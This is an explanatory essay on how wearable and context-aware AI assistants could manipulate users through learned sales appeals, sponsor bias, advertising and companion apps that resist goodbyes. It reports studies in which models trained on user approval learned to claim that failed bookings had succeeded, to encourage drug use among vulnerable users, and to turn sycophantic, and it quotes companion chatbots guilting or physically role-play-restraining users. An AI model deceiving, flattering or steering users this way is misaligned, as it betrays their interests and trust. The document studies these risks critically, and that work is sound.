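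Someone who wears an assistant every day gives it far more chances to learn than a participant in four short conversations does. Designers had the idea of adapting persuasion to a person's responses long before language models. *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention* (Kaptein and van Halteren, 2012) describes a field trial with 1,129 people that used "persuasion profiles" to personalise email reminders. A persuasion profile represents how a particular person responds to different means of persuasion. To use one, a system has to recognise the person, measure their responses and store what it has learned, all of which a wearable assistant could do.

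In a hypothetical case, an assistant makes 300 shopping suggestions in a month and has three ways to phrase them. Mentioning a discount leads to a purchase 4% of the time, mentioning that a friend bought the product 6% of the time, and telling a tired user that they deserve a treat 9% of the time. The assistant does not know these rates in advance and has to learn them from the user's reactions.

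If it uses each approach equally often, the expected number of purchases is:

100 × 0.04 + 100 × 0.06 + 100 × 0.09 = 19

Suppose it instead tries each approach 20 times and then uses the best one for the other 240 suggestions:

20 × (0.04 + 0.06 + 0.09) + 240 × 0.09 = 3.8 + 21.6 = 25.4

That is a third more purchases from the same number of suggestions. To achieve this, the assistant needs only a count of each approach's successes, not information about why it works.

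However, the second calculation assumes that 60 trials are enough to find the best approach. In 20 trials each, the discount, the friend message and the treat message would produce an average of 0.8, 1.2 and 1.8 purchases, so luck has a large effect. The treat message has a 15% chance (0.91²⁰) of producing no purchases, and it would produce more than each of the other two only 43% of the time. If the assistant broke ties at random, it would choose the treat message about 54% of the time, the friend message 29% and the discount 16%. Allowing for these mistakes, the expected total falls from about 25 to 21.

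| Strategy for 300 suggestions | Expected purchases |
|---|---|
| Use all three equally | 19.0 |
| Try each 20 times, then use whichever did best | 21.3 |
| Try each 20 times, then always use the true best | 25.4 |
| Know the best from the start | 27.0 |

To choose correctly about 95% of the time, the assistant would need roughly 400 trials of each approach, or four months of suggestions. By then, the user might have stopped responding to the repeated messages. Better algorithms reduce wasted trials by testing the weaker approaches less often as evidence accumulates, but they still have to learn from rare purchases.

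A company can avoid much of this delay by pooling data from its users. If 1,000 people each received the 60 trial suggestions, each approach would have 20,000 trials, with about 800, 1,200 and 1,800 purchases. Chance would be very unlikely to reverse that order. The pooled result might be wrong for a particular person, but the assistant could start from it with each new user and adjust as it collected data on them.

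Reactions that happen more often than purchases also speed up learning. Suppose the user looks at the suggested product five times as often as they buy it, at rates of 20%, 30% and 45%. With the same 20 trials of each approach, the assistant would now find the best one about four times out of five. This may be the main value of eye trackers and pulse sensors to a seller. Even if they can't reveal exactly what someone feels, they can provide feedback on every suggestion instead of one in ten or twenty. But people also look at things that annoy them, so an assistant that learns from glances may get better at attracting attention without selling any more.

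### How training can produce manipulation by accident

In the example, someone had given the assistant a sales target and a choice of messages. A feedback loop can also develop when a company only wants satisfied users. Developers commonly train models with reinforcement learning, which makes replies that earn a high reward more likely. If the reward depends on users' approval, the model can earn it by being useful, but also by flattering users or hiding bad news from them.

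*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied this with simulated users. The researchers started with Llama 3, a language model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave its replies the equivalent of a thumbs up or down. The researchers then retrained Llama 3 on this feedback over several rounds.

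In one scenario, a user asked the assistant to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the error and tended to rate the assistant poorly if it admitted the failure. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they wanted to go to New York in such weather. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to take drugs or steal, and rewarded it for supporting them, so the model learned to encourage them.

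Most real users would probably not reward such a therapist. The researchers therefore ran a version in which only 2% of users did so, while the rest preferred responsible advice. The model learned to recognise the vulnerable 2% from descriptions of their character, even when the descriptions did not say they were gullible, and gave harmful advice mainly to them. The experiment used written descriptions and did not involve sensing, but an assistant that can hear a user's voice and knows who they spend time with would have many more clues about who is vulnerable, and when.

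The researchers' fixes worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples did little for the therapy chatbot, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer people away from booking instead. When the therapy model was allowed to reason in private before it replied, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

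Williams and colleagues designed the vulnerable users to reward harmful replies, so their experiments show what training can do with such feedback, not how often real people give it. They also tested whether training the model to maximise approval over up to ten steps of a conversation made manipulation worse. Manipulation did not increase significantly, but the training was unstable. The concern that a system might change a user's habits now to earn rewards much later therefore remains largely untested.

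A model can also become less honest even when its feedback doesn't come from unusually vulnerable users. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, and instructed them to stay truthful. Twenty simulated people with different personalities compared pairs of messages, and the researchers trained the models on the messages that won.

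Training for popularity often made the models less honest, but not always. After one form of training, a Llama model's sales pitches beat those of the untrained version in 56% of comparisons, while the share that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. A Qwen model's social media posts won 57.5% of comparisons, and the share with detected disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The Llama model's posts also became more popular, but the share with disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. The gain in popularity also appeared outside the simulation, where real people favoured the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

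This problem arose in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and it also encouraged impulsive actions and fuelled anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

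OpenAI's tests with users had encouraged the release. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports, based on accounts from four employees, that users preferred the new version and were more likely to return to it each day. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone had warned that the new version seemed too eager to please and to keep conversations going. After users complained, OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. The update combined several changes, so it's unclear from this episode how much the ratings contributed. But the episode does show that a company can release a sycophantic model partly because users like it, without planning to manipulate anyone.

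Other evidence suggests that approval is an unreliable guide. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. Users preferred sycophantic responses, so training on their ratings could increase sycophancy. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that models were more sycophantic when given emotional context. That study used Reddit posts, but an assistant that can hear distress in someone's voice would have emotional context even when the person did not mention their feelings.

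*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of real conversations, examined exchanges with Anthropic's Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, replace their judgement with its own or lead them to act against their values. In a sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, interactions with moderate or severe signs of these risks received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The researchers could not tell how the same users would have rated a better reply. People who leave ratings may also differ from other users.

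Ratings like these don't always affect a model's behaviour directly. Developers often train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which replies people will prefer, and use its scores as the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had it choose the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out risky replies. Its choices were neither much more nor much less risky than average. A reward that includes honesty may therefore weaken the influence of users' approval, but this one did not make the chosen replies much less risky.

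Conversations in which users had acted against their values and visibly come to regret it received fewer thumbs-up ratings than average. Some of these users had sent messages that Claude drafted and then said that the words did not sound like their own. But where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, ratings were above average, probably because they did not realise that the beliefs were false. Developers can therefore use ratings to detect harm that users notice during the conversation, but not harm they notice later or never discover.

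A wearable assistant could make this problem worse or help solve it. A company that rewarded the assistant for every smile would train it on immediate reactions without anyone having to press a button. The same sensors could show whether someone who bought a yearly fitness plan was still exercising in March. The company could reward the assistant for that outcome instead of the sale, but it would have to wait months and keep watching the user in the meantime.

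## Trust, dependence and divided loyalty

An assistant that stays with a user long enough to learn whether a fitness plan helped would also have months to earn that user's trust. People are usually wary of a pitch when they can see who profits from it. Lachman (2026), in *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?*, points out that anyone facing a billboard or a used-car salesman knows about the profit motive and can walk away. Users may be less wary of a restaurant tip from an assistant that found their keys that morning.

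Part of this trust is reasonable. If an assistant has given correct directions fifty times, it makes sense to follow the fifty-first. But a good record with directions says little about whether the assistant takes money for restaurant tips. Let S mean that it favours sponsors and L that it serves only its user. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing its record are:

P(S | record) / P(L | record) = [P(record | S) / P(record | L)] × [P(S) / P(L)]

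Nobody pays an assistant to give wrong directions to the dentist, so an assistant that takes payments would give directions as good as one that doesn't. The likelihood ratio for good directions is therefore 1, and the odds don't change. A user who initially thought there was a one-in-four chance that the assistant took payments should still think so after fifty good directions. Most people probably don't judge an assistant's competence separately from its loyalty.

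An assistant's fluent, immediate answers can sound expert even when they are wrong. Habit makes users less likely to notice the errors, because checking takes effort. Someone wearing earbuds has to take out a phone to compare restaurants, and may stop bothering after weeks without a bad tip. Leaving the assistant also gets harder once it holds the user's calendar and a memory of past conversations.

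Warmth can add to trust too. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reviews earlier experiments in which people disclosed more to humanlike agents, trusted them more and complied with them more often. A developer whose platform hosted tens of thousands of chatbots expected users to keep their distance but found them willing to form relationships with the software, according to MIT Technology Review's *We Need to Talk About the Power of AI to Manipulate Humans*. But warmth doesn't always help a persuader. In Yazan and colleagues' flood experiment, praise and emojis made a neutral assistant less effective.

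### Seven asymmetries

Rosenberg argues that a conversation between a person and an AI agent can be lopsided in seven ways. The table pairs each with a familiar human case.

| Asymmetry | The agent's advantage | Human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | It has data about the user, who sees only an invented persona | A private banker with a client's file |
| Emotional | It can estimate the user's feelings, while its own expressions are artificial | A salesperson with a practised smile |
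| Continuity | The platform records which tactics worked, even if the user meets a new character each time | Sales staff who share notes on customers |
| Information | It can cite more facts than the user can check | A mechanic explaining a repair |
| Strategic | Developers can train it in sales, negotiation and psychology | A trained negotiator |
| Intelligence | It may reason and plan better than the user | A lawyer bargaining with a layperson |
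| Authority | The user defers to it as an expert | A doctor or financial adviser |

These seven differ from their human equivalents mostly in degree, and in being combined, so Rosenberg goes too far in saying that several have no human equivalent. A private banker does not accompany clients to dinner, and a salesperson can fake a smile but cannot change faces for each customer. In *Privacy Lost*, a 2023 short film that Rosenberg discusses, three family members wear AI glasses in a restaurant, and each sees a different computer-generated server designed to sell more to that person. Rosenberg also cites research in which people trusted an artificial face more when a little of their own was blended into it.

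The evidence is uneven. Familiarity gave almost no benefit in political arguments but a large one in the investment experiment. On emotion, an article from the University of Sydney cites experiments in which GPT-4 wrote more empathetically than people, but the evidence on bodily signals comes from one small experiment. The evidence for continuity comes from email reminders, which are very different from months of conversation.

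There is better evidence that information makes AI persuasive, since Hackenburg and colleagues' models became more persuasive when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Rational persuasion also relies on facts. An imbalance in information becomes a problem when an agent picks only the facts that favour a sponsor, or cites so many that nobody could check them.

Rosenberg's example of strategic skill is DeepNash, a DeepMind system that learned to bluff in the board game Stratego. Bluffing about hidden pieces under fixed rules is weak evidence that an AI can sell cars. Intelligence is also weak evidence of sales skill. Current models reason better than most people on many tasks, but good reasoning may not make someone want a yearly fitness plan. In the flood experiment, many people abandoned the experts' advice after an assistant argued against it. They may have deferred to the assistant's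 authority or found its arguments convincing.

All these advantages could also work for the user. An assistant that knows its user well and has read every car review would be a great help in a showroom, provided it acts in the user's interest.

### A quiet café and a paying one

An assistant has divided loyalty when it acts for its user but also has a reason to serve someone whose interests may conflict with the user's. Suppose a user asks for a quiet café nearby. North suits the request best and scores 8 out of 10. South scores 7, but pays the assistant's maker £2 for each customer. The assistant ranks them by:

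score = fit + w × payment in pounds

Here *w* is the amount of fit the maker will give up for £1. If *w* is zero, North wins. The two tie when *w* is 0.5, because 7 + 2 × 0.5 = 8, and South wins above that. The user then loses one point of fit, but may still spend a pleasant hour at South.

This makes the bias hard to notice. A small payment can decide the choice when two cafés score almost the same and either looks sensible. If South scored only 3, *w* would have to exceed 2.5 before the assistant chose it, and the user would hear on walking in that it was the wrong choice. Small losses still add up over hundreds of choices, and North loses customers although it is the better café.

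The assistant can favour South without saying anything false:

- Omission: it recommends South and never mentions North.
- Ordering: it names both, with South first. This probably matters more in an earbud than on a screen, because a listener cannot glance down the list and may stop at the first acceptable option.
- Framing: it says, "South has a quiet back room. North is a seven-minute walk." Both statements are true, but North is quiet throughout and South is six minutes away.

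Augmented-reality glasses could manipulate people by changing what they see. Rosenberg describes software that makes an aisle of expensive products look brighter or puts up virtual barriers so that a shopper misses something.

An assistant may leave out options without anyone paying for the omission. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Meta bets big on wearable AI, new AI agent* that Meta's agent Muse can book reservations and order groceries, and that Meta's partners include OpenTable. If an agent can book only through certain partners, it may leave other restaurants out of its suggestions for purely technical reasons. Either way, the user gets one answer and can't see what the assistant would have said without the partnership. Lawyers and trustees owe their clients a legal duty of loyalty partly because clients have the same difficulty.

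### Who pays for assistants

ChatGPT is the largest experiment in funding an assistant through advertising. In January, OpenAI promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that ads would not influence answers, that advertisers would not see conversations and that it would not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. It began testing ads in the United States on 9 February, for adults on the free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription.

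ChatGPT's ad business grew quickly. By the end of August, it was bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported a total of 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers so far. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported 83 countries, and 20,000 advertisers as recently as late August.

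ChatGPT's ads appear in a labelled space below an answer, and OpenAI is also testing them while users wait for an image to generate. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reported that a language model works out what the user wants from several turns of conversation, and the system then runs an auction among advertisers. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, the system can draw on the current chat, general location and language. If the user has switched on personalisation, it can also use past chats, stored memories and reactions to earlier ads.

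The same page sets out the limits. Advertisers receive totals such as views and clicks, but no chats, names or precise locations. OpenAI does not show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s, or near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics. People can avoid ads by paying for a plan without them, or by staying on the free plan and accepting fewer messages and the possible loss of tools such as image generation.

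The wording of one term has changed since launch. In February, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) told users that if several advertisers were eligible, the ad most relevant to the chat would come first. By late October, the help page listed advertisers' bids alongside relevance. The February description may have left out the bids, but the later one has the same form as the café formula. OpenAI applies its formula to the ads and says it does not apply it to the answers.

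The ads also have their own feedback loop. In most campaigns, advertisers now pay per click or use bidding that OpenAI optimises for an outcome such as a purchase. The system that places ads below the answers therefore has a sales target, even if the chat model has none.

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used what people say or type to its AI to help choose the posts and ads they see on its other services. Meta (2025) gives the example of someone who chats about hiking and later sees ads for boots. The assistant itself need not promote anything during the chat. Meta says it does not use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show ads.

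Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* notes that Facebook's policy covers prompts, replies, requested actions and feedback, and that Facebook also records what other people tell the AI about a user. For example, Ana could tell her own assistant that her friend is worn out.

Meta has announced a method for its glasses, called Private Processing, that handles data in sealed virtual machines the company says it cannot look inside (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta looks to reassure AI users it can be trusted*). Fried (2026), in *Meta's new motto*, calls the emphasis on privacy a major shift for a company built on customer data. Sealed processing would protect the wearer from curious employees and some kinds of leak. It does not affect whose interests the assistant serves, since software can favor one option over another inside a sealed machine as easily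 as outside one.

### The case for advertising, and the reply

ChatGPT is expensive to run, and many of its more than a billion weekly users pay nothing. OpenAI's main argument for advertising is that it gives these users access to a better model with fewer limits. OpenAI also says that ads help small businesses find customers, and that an ad for a meal kit can be useful to someone planning dinner.

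OpenAI says that its ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that, by default, ChatGPT has no access to the ad shown below its reply. If so, the model can't tailor its reply to favor the advertiser. In March, the company reported that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users seldom dismissed them.

Critics doubt that this separation will last. *OpenAI’s New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, asks how users could trust a model's answers if a company trained it to bring in advertising revenue. OpenAI says it doesn't train its models this way, so the objection is to what it might do later. But the pressure to do so will grow with the revenue, and outsiders have little way to check whether it has. OpenAI also plans to explore "more native ways" for businesses to reach people in ChatGPT, which could reduce the separation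 between answers and ads.

The trust measures are weaker evidence than they look, because one would expect steady trust scores whether ads left the assistant's answers alone or changed them in ways nobody noticed. In Rahman and colleagues' investment experiment, a profile changed people's rankings without detectably affecting how much they trusted the assistant.

An answer that isn't influenced by advertising can still make the ad beneath it more effective. OpenAI writes that ChatGPT can help people "frame the decision, establish criteria, understand alternatives" before they act. Someone who has just accepted an assistant's view that a weeknight recipe should take under twenty minutes is a good prospect for a twenty-minute meal kit, and may welcome the offer. On the hidden-influence view, this is hardly manipulation, because the ad is clearly labeled and the user can see why it is there.

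Critics also ask how a model could recognise every sensitive topic among billions of personal questions. According to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI's safeguards check whether a conversation is suitable for ads and help keep ads away from emotionally vulnerable users. This requires the system to detect vulnerability, and a less scrupulous company would want to use the same detector to target vulnerable users with late-night offers. A wearable could detect vulnerability from a shaking voice as well as from typed words.

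Rosenberg worries more about propaganda than about an AI that uses the same methods to sell people extra dishes, which he does not regard as a threat to society. OpenAI currently accepts no political advertising, so its present system is much milder than the simulated couple in the coffeehouse. The strongest objection to it concerns what advertising revenue may encourage later.

### Companions that resist a goodbye

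Even without a sponsor, a company can profit from people's attachment to its assistant. Companion apps offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, and most earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so they have a reason to keep people talking. De Freitas and colleagues studied what these apps do when a user tries to leave.

They audited six popular apps with 200 conversations each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." Two of the researchers classified the replies to the farewell. Across five of the apps, they judged 37.4% of these replies to be emotionally manipulative. The share ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, with Character.AI at 26.5% and Replika at 31%. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness service run by a public benefit corporation, had none.

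About a third of the manipulative replies only suggested that the user was leaving too soon, as a friend might at the end of a party. Excluding these replies lowers the overall figure to about 25%. Others were harder to defend, including appeals to guilt and role-play in which the companion physically stopped the user from leaving. The audit doesn't show that anyone designed these replies. Some of the apps host characters written by users, and a language model trained on fiction could produce clingy characters without being told to.

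The researchers tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion that ran on GPT-4. Each participant then chose a farewell message and received one of six replies at random. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average extra seconds | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 15.9 | 0.23 |
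| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 97.8 | 3.60 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 63.3 | 1.59 |
| Demands an answer | 55.1 | 1.46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43.1 | 0.98 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 41.7 | 0.93 |

All five tactics kept people chatting longer than a friendly goodbye did. The paper's headline figure is an increase of up to 14 times, or about three more messages and 82 more seconds. The "one more thing" reply worked best. Participants' later ratings of their feelings suggested that it worked by making them curious, and that the other replies led them to send more messages by making them angry. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects, although guilt might matter more to someone who has used an AI companion for a year.

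Among 250 of the people who wrote back, three quarters repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite, even to a chatbot that had described grabbing them, and one offered to talk again after eight. Their habit of being polite to other people kept them talking to the software a little longer.

The researchers paid these participants and told them to say goodbye, so the figures may not apply to people who really need to leave. In a further experiment, people who encountered these tactics were more inclined to give up the app and speak badly of it, especially when the companion was coercive or needy. Arousing curiosity therefore looks like the most attractive tactic for a company, since it kept people longest and provoked little anger.

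A text chatbot that tries to keep users from leaving depends on them saying they are about to go, which they did in only 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of chat records. A wearable assistant could pick up signs that someone is about to leave without being told, such as the sound of a bag being zipped shut or a hand reaching for the glasses, and bring up another topic at that moment.

### Confidences that change hands

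People tell AI companions things they might not tell anyone else, and the company that holds this information may not last. Lawsuits are one threat to such companies, and Character.AI, for example, has faced several over the deaths of minors who used its app. If a companion company went bankrupt, it might sell its chat records along with the rest of the business.

The terms of such a sale could exclude the data of under-18s, but that would protect only the minors the company had correctly identified. Adults' records would still go to an owner they did not choose.

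The new owner might treat the records with care, but a log of someone's loneliest evenings would help a seller learn which appeals that person finds hard to refuse. If the company had made a wearable, the log could include friends such as Ana, who never opened an account.

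## How this differs from advertising and mass media

Long before companion apps existed, sellers looked for appeals that people find hard to refuse. Suppose four sellers want the same person to buy the yearly fitness plan. The first runs a television ad, and the second buys an online ad aimed at people who have searched for gyms. The third employs a salesperson at a gym's front desk. The fourth pays the maker of the person's assistant for each sale.

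| Feature | Broadcast advertisement | Targeted online advertisement | Salesperson | Sponsored context-aware assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the person | Averages for the audience | Past behaviour, interests, rough location | What the customer says and shows | Lasting facts and the present situation |
| Timing | Set by the programme schedule | When the person is online | During a visit or call | Whenever the device is on |
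| Reply to objections | None | None, though a different ad may follow | Immediate | Immediate |
| Visibility of the sponsor | Usually obvious | Usually labelled | Obvious in a shop | Obvious only if the assistant discloses it |
| Ease of walking away | Easy | Easy | Awkward | Easy to refuse one offer, harder to give up the assistant |
| Cost per person | Very low | Low | High | Low once the system exists |
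| What outsiders can see | Everything | Little, unless the platform publishes its ads | Whatever bystanders hear | Usually nothing |

Most of the assistant's advantages already exist in other kinds of selling. Salespeople answer objections, and online ads use personal data. The assistant is unusual because it could combine a salesperson's flexibility with a cost closer to that of an ad.

The less a sales pitch costs, the less it has to influence people to be profitable. If a pitch costs *c* per person and a sale earns *v*, the pitch pays for itself when it raises the chance of a sale by more than *c*/*v*. Suppose the fitness plan earns the seller £50. A salesperson whose time costs £5 per customer has to win one extra sale in every ten conversations to break even. If the same conversation with an assistant costs 5p, one extra sale in a thousand is enough. These prices are invented, but they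 show how a seller could profit from an assistant that hardly influences anyone.

### Digital market manipulation and the hypernudge

In 1999, the legal scholars Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar coined the term "market manipulation" for the way companies profit from predictable errors of judgement, such as seeing $9.99 as closer to $9 than to $10. In *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014), Ryan Calo argued that digital technology would let companies exploit the errors of each individual customer. A price ending in 99 cents works on shoppers in general, but a company that records what a customer does can learn when that particular person makes mistakes and design the whole transaction around those mistakes.

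Calo describes how a company might model its customers' normal behaviour, then search millions of transactions for cases where someone behaved unexpectedly and to the company's advantage. It would record the circumstances and watch for them to recur. For example, it might discover that people pay more for silver jewellery after a power cut.

The company also no longer has to wait for customers to come shopping. Calo compares this with door-to-door selling, for which US regulators introduced a cooling-off period in 1972. Someone who answers the door has not had time to start thinking critically, and cannot easily end the visit without being rude. The late-night offer works in the same way as one of Calo's examples, in which a doughnut shop texts a person who is trying not to snack when they are least able to resist.

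Calo argues that salespeople have always sized up their customers and advertisers have always automated, but that nobody had yet combined the two on a large scale. He calls this combination the "systemization of the personal". Much personalisation is helpful, such as larger text for someone with poor eyesight, so Calo would have regulators intervene only where the interests of the company and the customer clearly diverge.

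The companies in Calo's article change an ad's wording or a website's layout, for example by calling a toothpaste "best selling" in ads shown to people who like to follow the crowd. A customer can't ask the ad whether the toothpaste is any good. Calo did not foresee that software could hold a sales conversation, or that customers might rely on the same software for help with the rest of their day.

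Karen Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, described nudges that keep rearranging a person's options in response to what that person does and to patterns in data about everyone else. A speed hump is a fixed nudge, and it slows ambulances as well as speeding cars. Google Maps also guides drivers without forcing them, but when a driver ignores a turn, it works out a new route from the car's position and the traffic. Hypernudges can also reach far more people than a speed hump, which affects one or two cars at a time, because a change to Facebook's software can affect millions of people at once.

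Yeung claims that this makes hypernudges extremely powerful, and that clicking "I accept" does not make them legitimate. One study Yeung cites estimated that reading every privacy policy one comes across online would take 244 hours a year. Even people who read them all would have agreed only to the use of their data. Yeung argues that consent to deception is separate and must be specific.

Google Maps is a reassuring example because the driver chooses the destination, whereas a sponsored assistant may steer the user toward a goal the sponsor chose. Yeung's theory of hypernudges also has a gap. Hypernudges work by ranking and highlighting information so that people choose without much thought, but a language model can also give reasons. A chatbot that has spent ten minutes making a case is harder to accuse of bypassing someone's reasoning, even if it left out every fact that counted against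 its sponsor.

Neither theory came with measurements of how strong the influence would be. Calo acknowledges that the article is partly speculative and relies on the argument that companies will adopt these techniques if they are profitable.

### The argument for a difference in kind

Writing for CEPA, a policy research centre, Rosenberg contrasts a salesperson's conversation with a document that makes the same arguments to everyone. Combined with the work of Calo and Yeung, this suggests an argument that context-aware assistants differ from older media in kind:

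1. The assistant knows the person's present situation.
2. It adapts during the encounter.
3. Its messages come from a helper the person trusts.
4. Nobody else sees or hears them.
5. Therefore, people's usual defences against persuasion fail.

Advertisers have long used people's situations. Supermarkets put sweets by the till, and Calo mentions billboards that change with the radio habits of passing drivers. Phone coupons timed by location went further, often with modest gains. But sweets by the till are on display to everyone in the queue, whereas an assistant could suggest them only to shoppers who have not eaten since breakfast. This precision makes honest suggestions more useful and dishonest ones more effective. The first premise is therefore true, but the difference it describes is one of degree.

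Competent salespeople also adapt during an encounter, and doing so may not help much. In the experiments by Argyle and colleagues, people who conversed with the AI did not clearly change their attitudes more than people who read one generic message. One conversational method, based on a counselling technique called motivational interviewing, had no significant effect on attitudes to immigration. Hackenburg and colleagues did find an advantage for conversation, so the evidence is mixed. A stronger reason for concern is that an assistant's maker can pool what it learns from millions of users, which no salesperson can do.

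Trusted advisers with something to sell are not new either. Calo gives the example of a US estate agent who helps someone buy a house but receives part of the sale commission, and so earns more if the buyer pays more. However, the law already imposes a duty of loyalty on some trusted advisers, such as lawyers and trustees, that it does not impose on ordinary sellers. An estate agent also advises a buyer on one purchase, whereas an assistant could advise its user on lunch, exercise and insurance in the same afternoon. Good advice about lunch might make the user more willing to accept the assistant's choice of insurer.

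The assistant's maker has a reason to protect this trust, since users who notice the assistant favouring a sponsor may stop taking its advice. But users are unlikely to notice a bias as small as the one between the two cafés.

### Messages that nobody else hears

Rivals, journalists and regulators can all see a false claim in a television advertisement and challenge it. Targeted advertising weakened this protection before AI assistants arrived. Kim, Dahlke and colleagues had to build special software to find out which political ads people saw on Facebook before the 2016 US presidential election (*Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, 2026).

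About 13,500 people agreed to use the software, which worked like an ad blocker but copied ads instead of blocking them. Over six weeks, it collected 59,771 ads that the researchers classed as voter suppression, such as calls to boycott the election. All of them came from groups that had not reported their campaigning to the federal authorities. The study appeared more than nine years after the vote.

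Kim and colleagues then checked official records to see who had voted. After they weighted the groups to make them comparable, turnout was 65.89% among people who had seen such ads and 67.75% among those who had not, a gap of 1.86 percentage points. The estimated gap was much larger among the ads' main targets, non-white residents of mostly minority counties in closely contested states.

The researchers did not randomly assign who saw the ads, so something else about these voters may explain part of the gap. The gap was also not statistically significant when they compared the exposed group only with people who had seen other political ads, or only with people who had seen none. The study is better evidence that a large campaign can escape public notice than that the campaign kept people from voting.

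These ads at least had fixed words and pictures that software could copy. Facebook's owner also gave Congress details of some of them, including interests the buyers had targeted, such as "Martin Luther King, Jr." But a remark spoken into one person's ear leaves nothing for an outsider to copy. With augmented-reality glasses, even people standing side by side may see different things. Rosenberg imagines a sports fan who sees someone walk past in a shirt of the fan's favourite team that advertises a nearby bar. The people around the fan may not see the shirt.

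Private persuasion predates digital technology, and few people record what a salesperson says on the doorstep. But an assistant's maker might keep a complete log. Calo notes that detailed records of digital transactions can make fraud easier to detect and reverse. An investigator with access to the logs could therefore learn more about an assistant's sales methods than about a door-to-door salesperson's.

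But the company decides which logs to keep, and the logs would contain private details about the user and friends such as Ana. An investigation months later also can't replace an immediate reply. If an assistant tells someone that the North café is too far away, North's owner has no chance to point out that it is only a minute further than South.

### Whether the usual defences fail

People defend themselves against persuasion by recognising a sales pitch and discounting it, comparing prices, asking a friend or leaving. The four premises give reasons to expect these defences to weaken, but they don't show that the defences fail. For example, someone whose assistant recommends the yearly plan can still ask Ana whether she ever uses hers.

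Telling people that a message targets them may not help much. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested pop-up warnings on political ads tailored to personality. People still found the tailored ads more persuasive than the others. After disclosure, people rated the chatbot that could read their pulse and pupils as less persuasive, but its effect on their opinions was not detectably smaller.

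An assistant could also strengthen people's defences. Calo cites the legal scholar Scott Peppet, who expected augmented reality to help shoppers compare prices and contract terms, for example by pointing a phone's camera at a product. An assistant that worked only for its user could make these comparisons for every offer and mention what the seller left out.

The closest human equivalent of a sponsored assistant is a good friend who is around all day and secretly earns commission. Sellers could always have hired such friends, but hardly any could have afforded one for each customer. No single feature of the assistant makes it different in kind, but making this arrangement cheap enough to use on millions of people would be a large enough change to justify new rules.

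### How much conventional advertising achieves

People have often feared persuasion more than the evidence justified. The best measurements come from politics, where campaigns spend heavily and researchers can test real advertisements. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments with 34,000 people during the 2016 US presidential campaign. Each week, they randomly assigned some people to watch one or two current campaign ads and others to watch a car insurance ad. Everyone then rated the candidates and said how they intended to vote.

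The 49 political ads moved ratings of the candidates by an average of 0.049 points on a scale from 1 to 5, which is about the same as one viewer in twenty changing their rating by one point. The average effect on voting intentions was 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

A small average effect could hide large effects on a few people, which would make targeting valuable. Coppock and colleagues looked for such differences and found little sign of them. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded similarly, as did people inside and outside the most contested states. Attack ads worked about as well as positive ones. However, the contexts they compared were things like the stage of the campaign and the state where a viewer lived. They did not test whether people were easier to persuade when they were tired or with friends.

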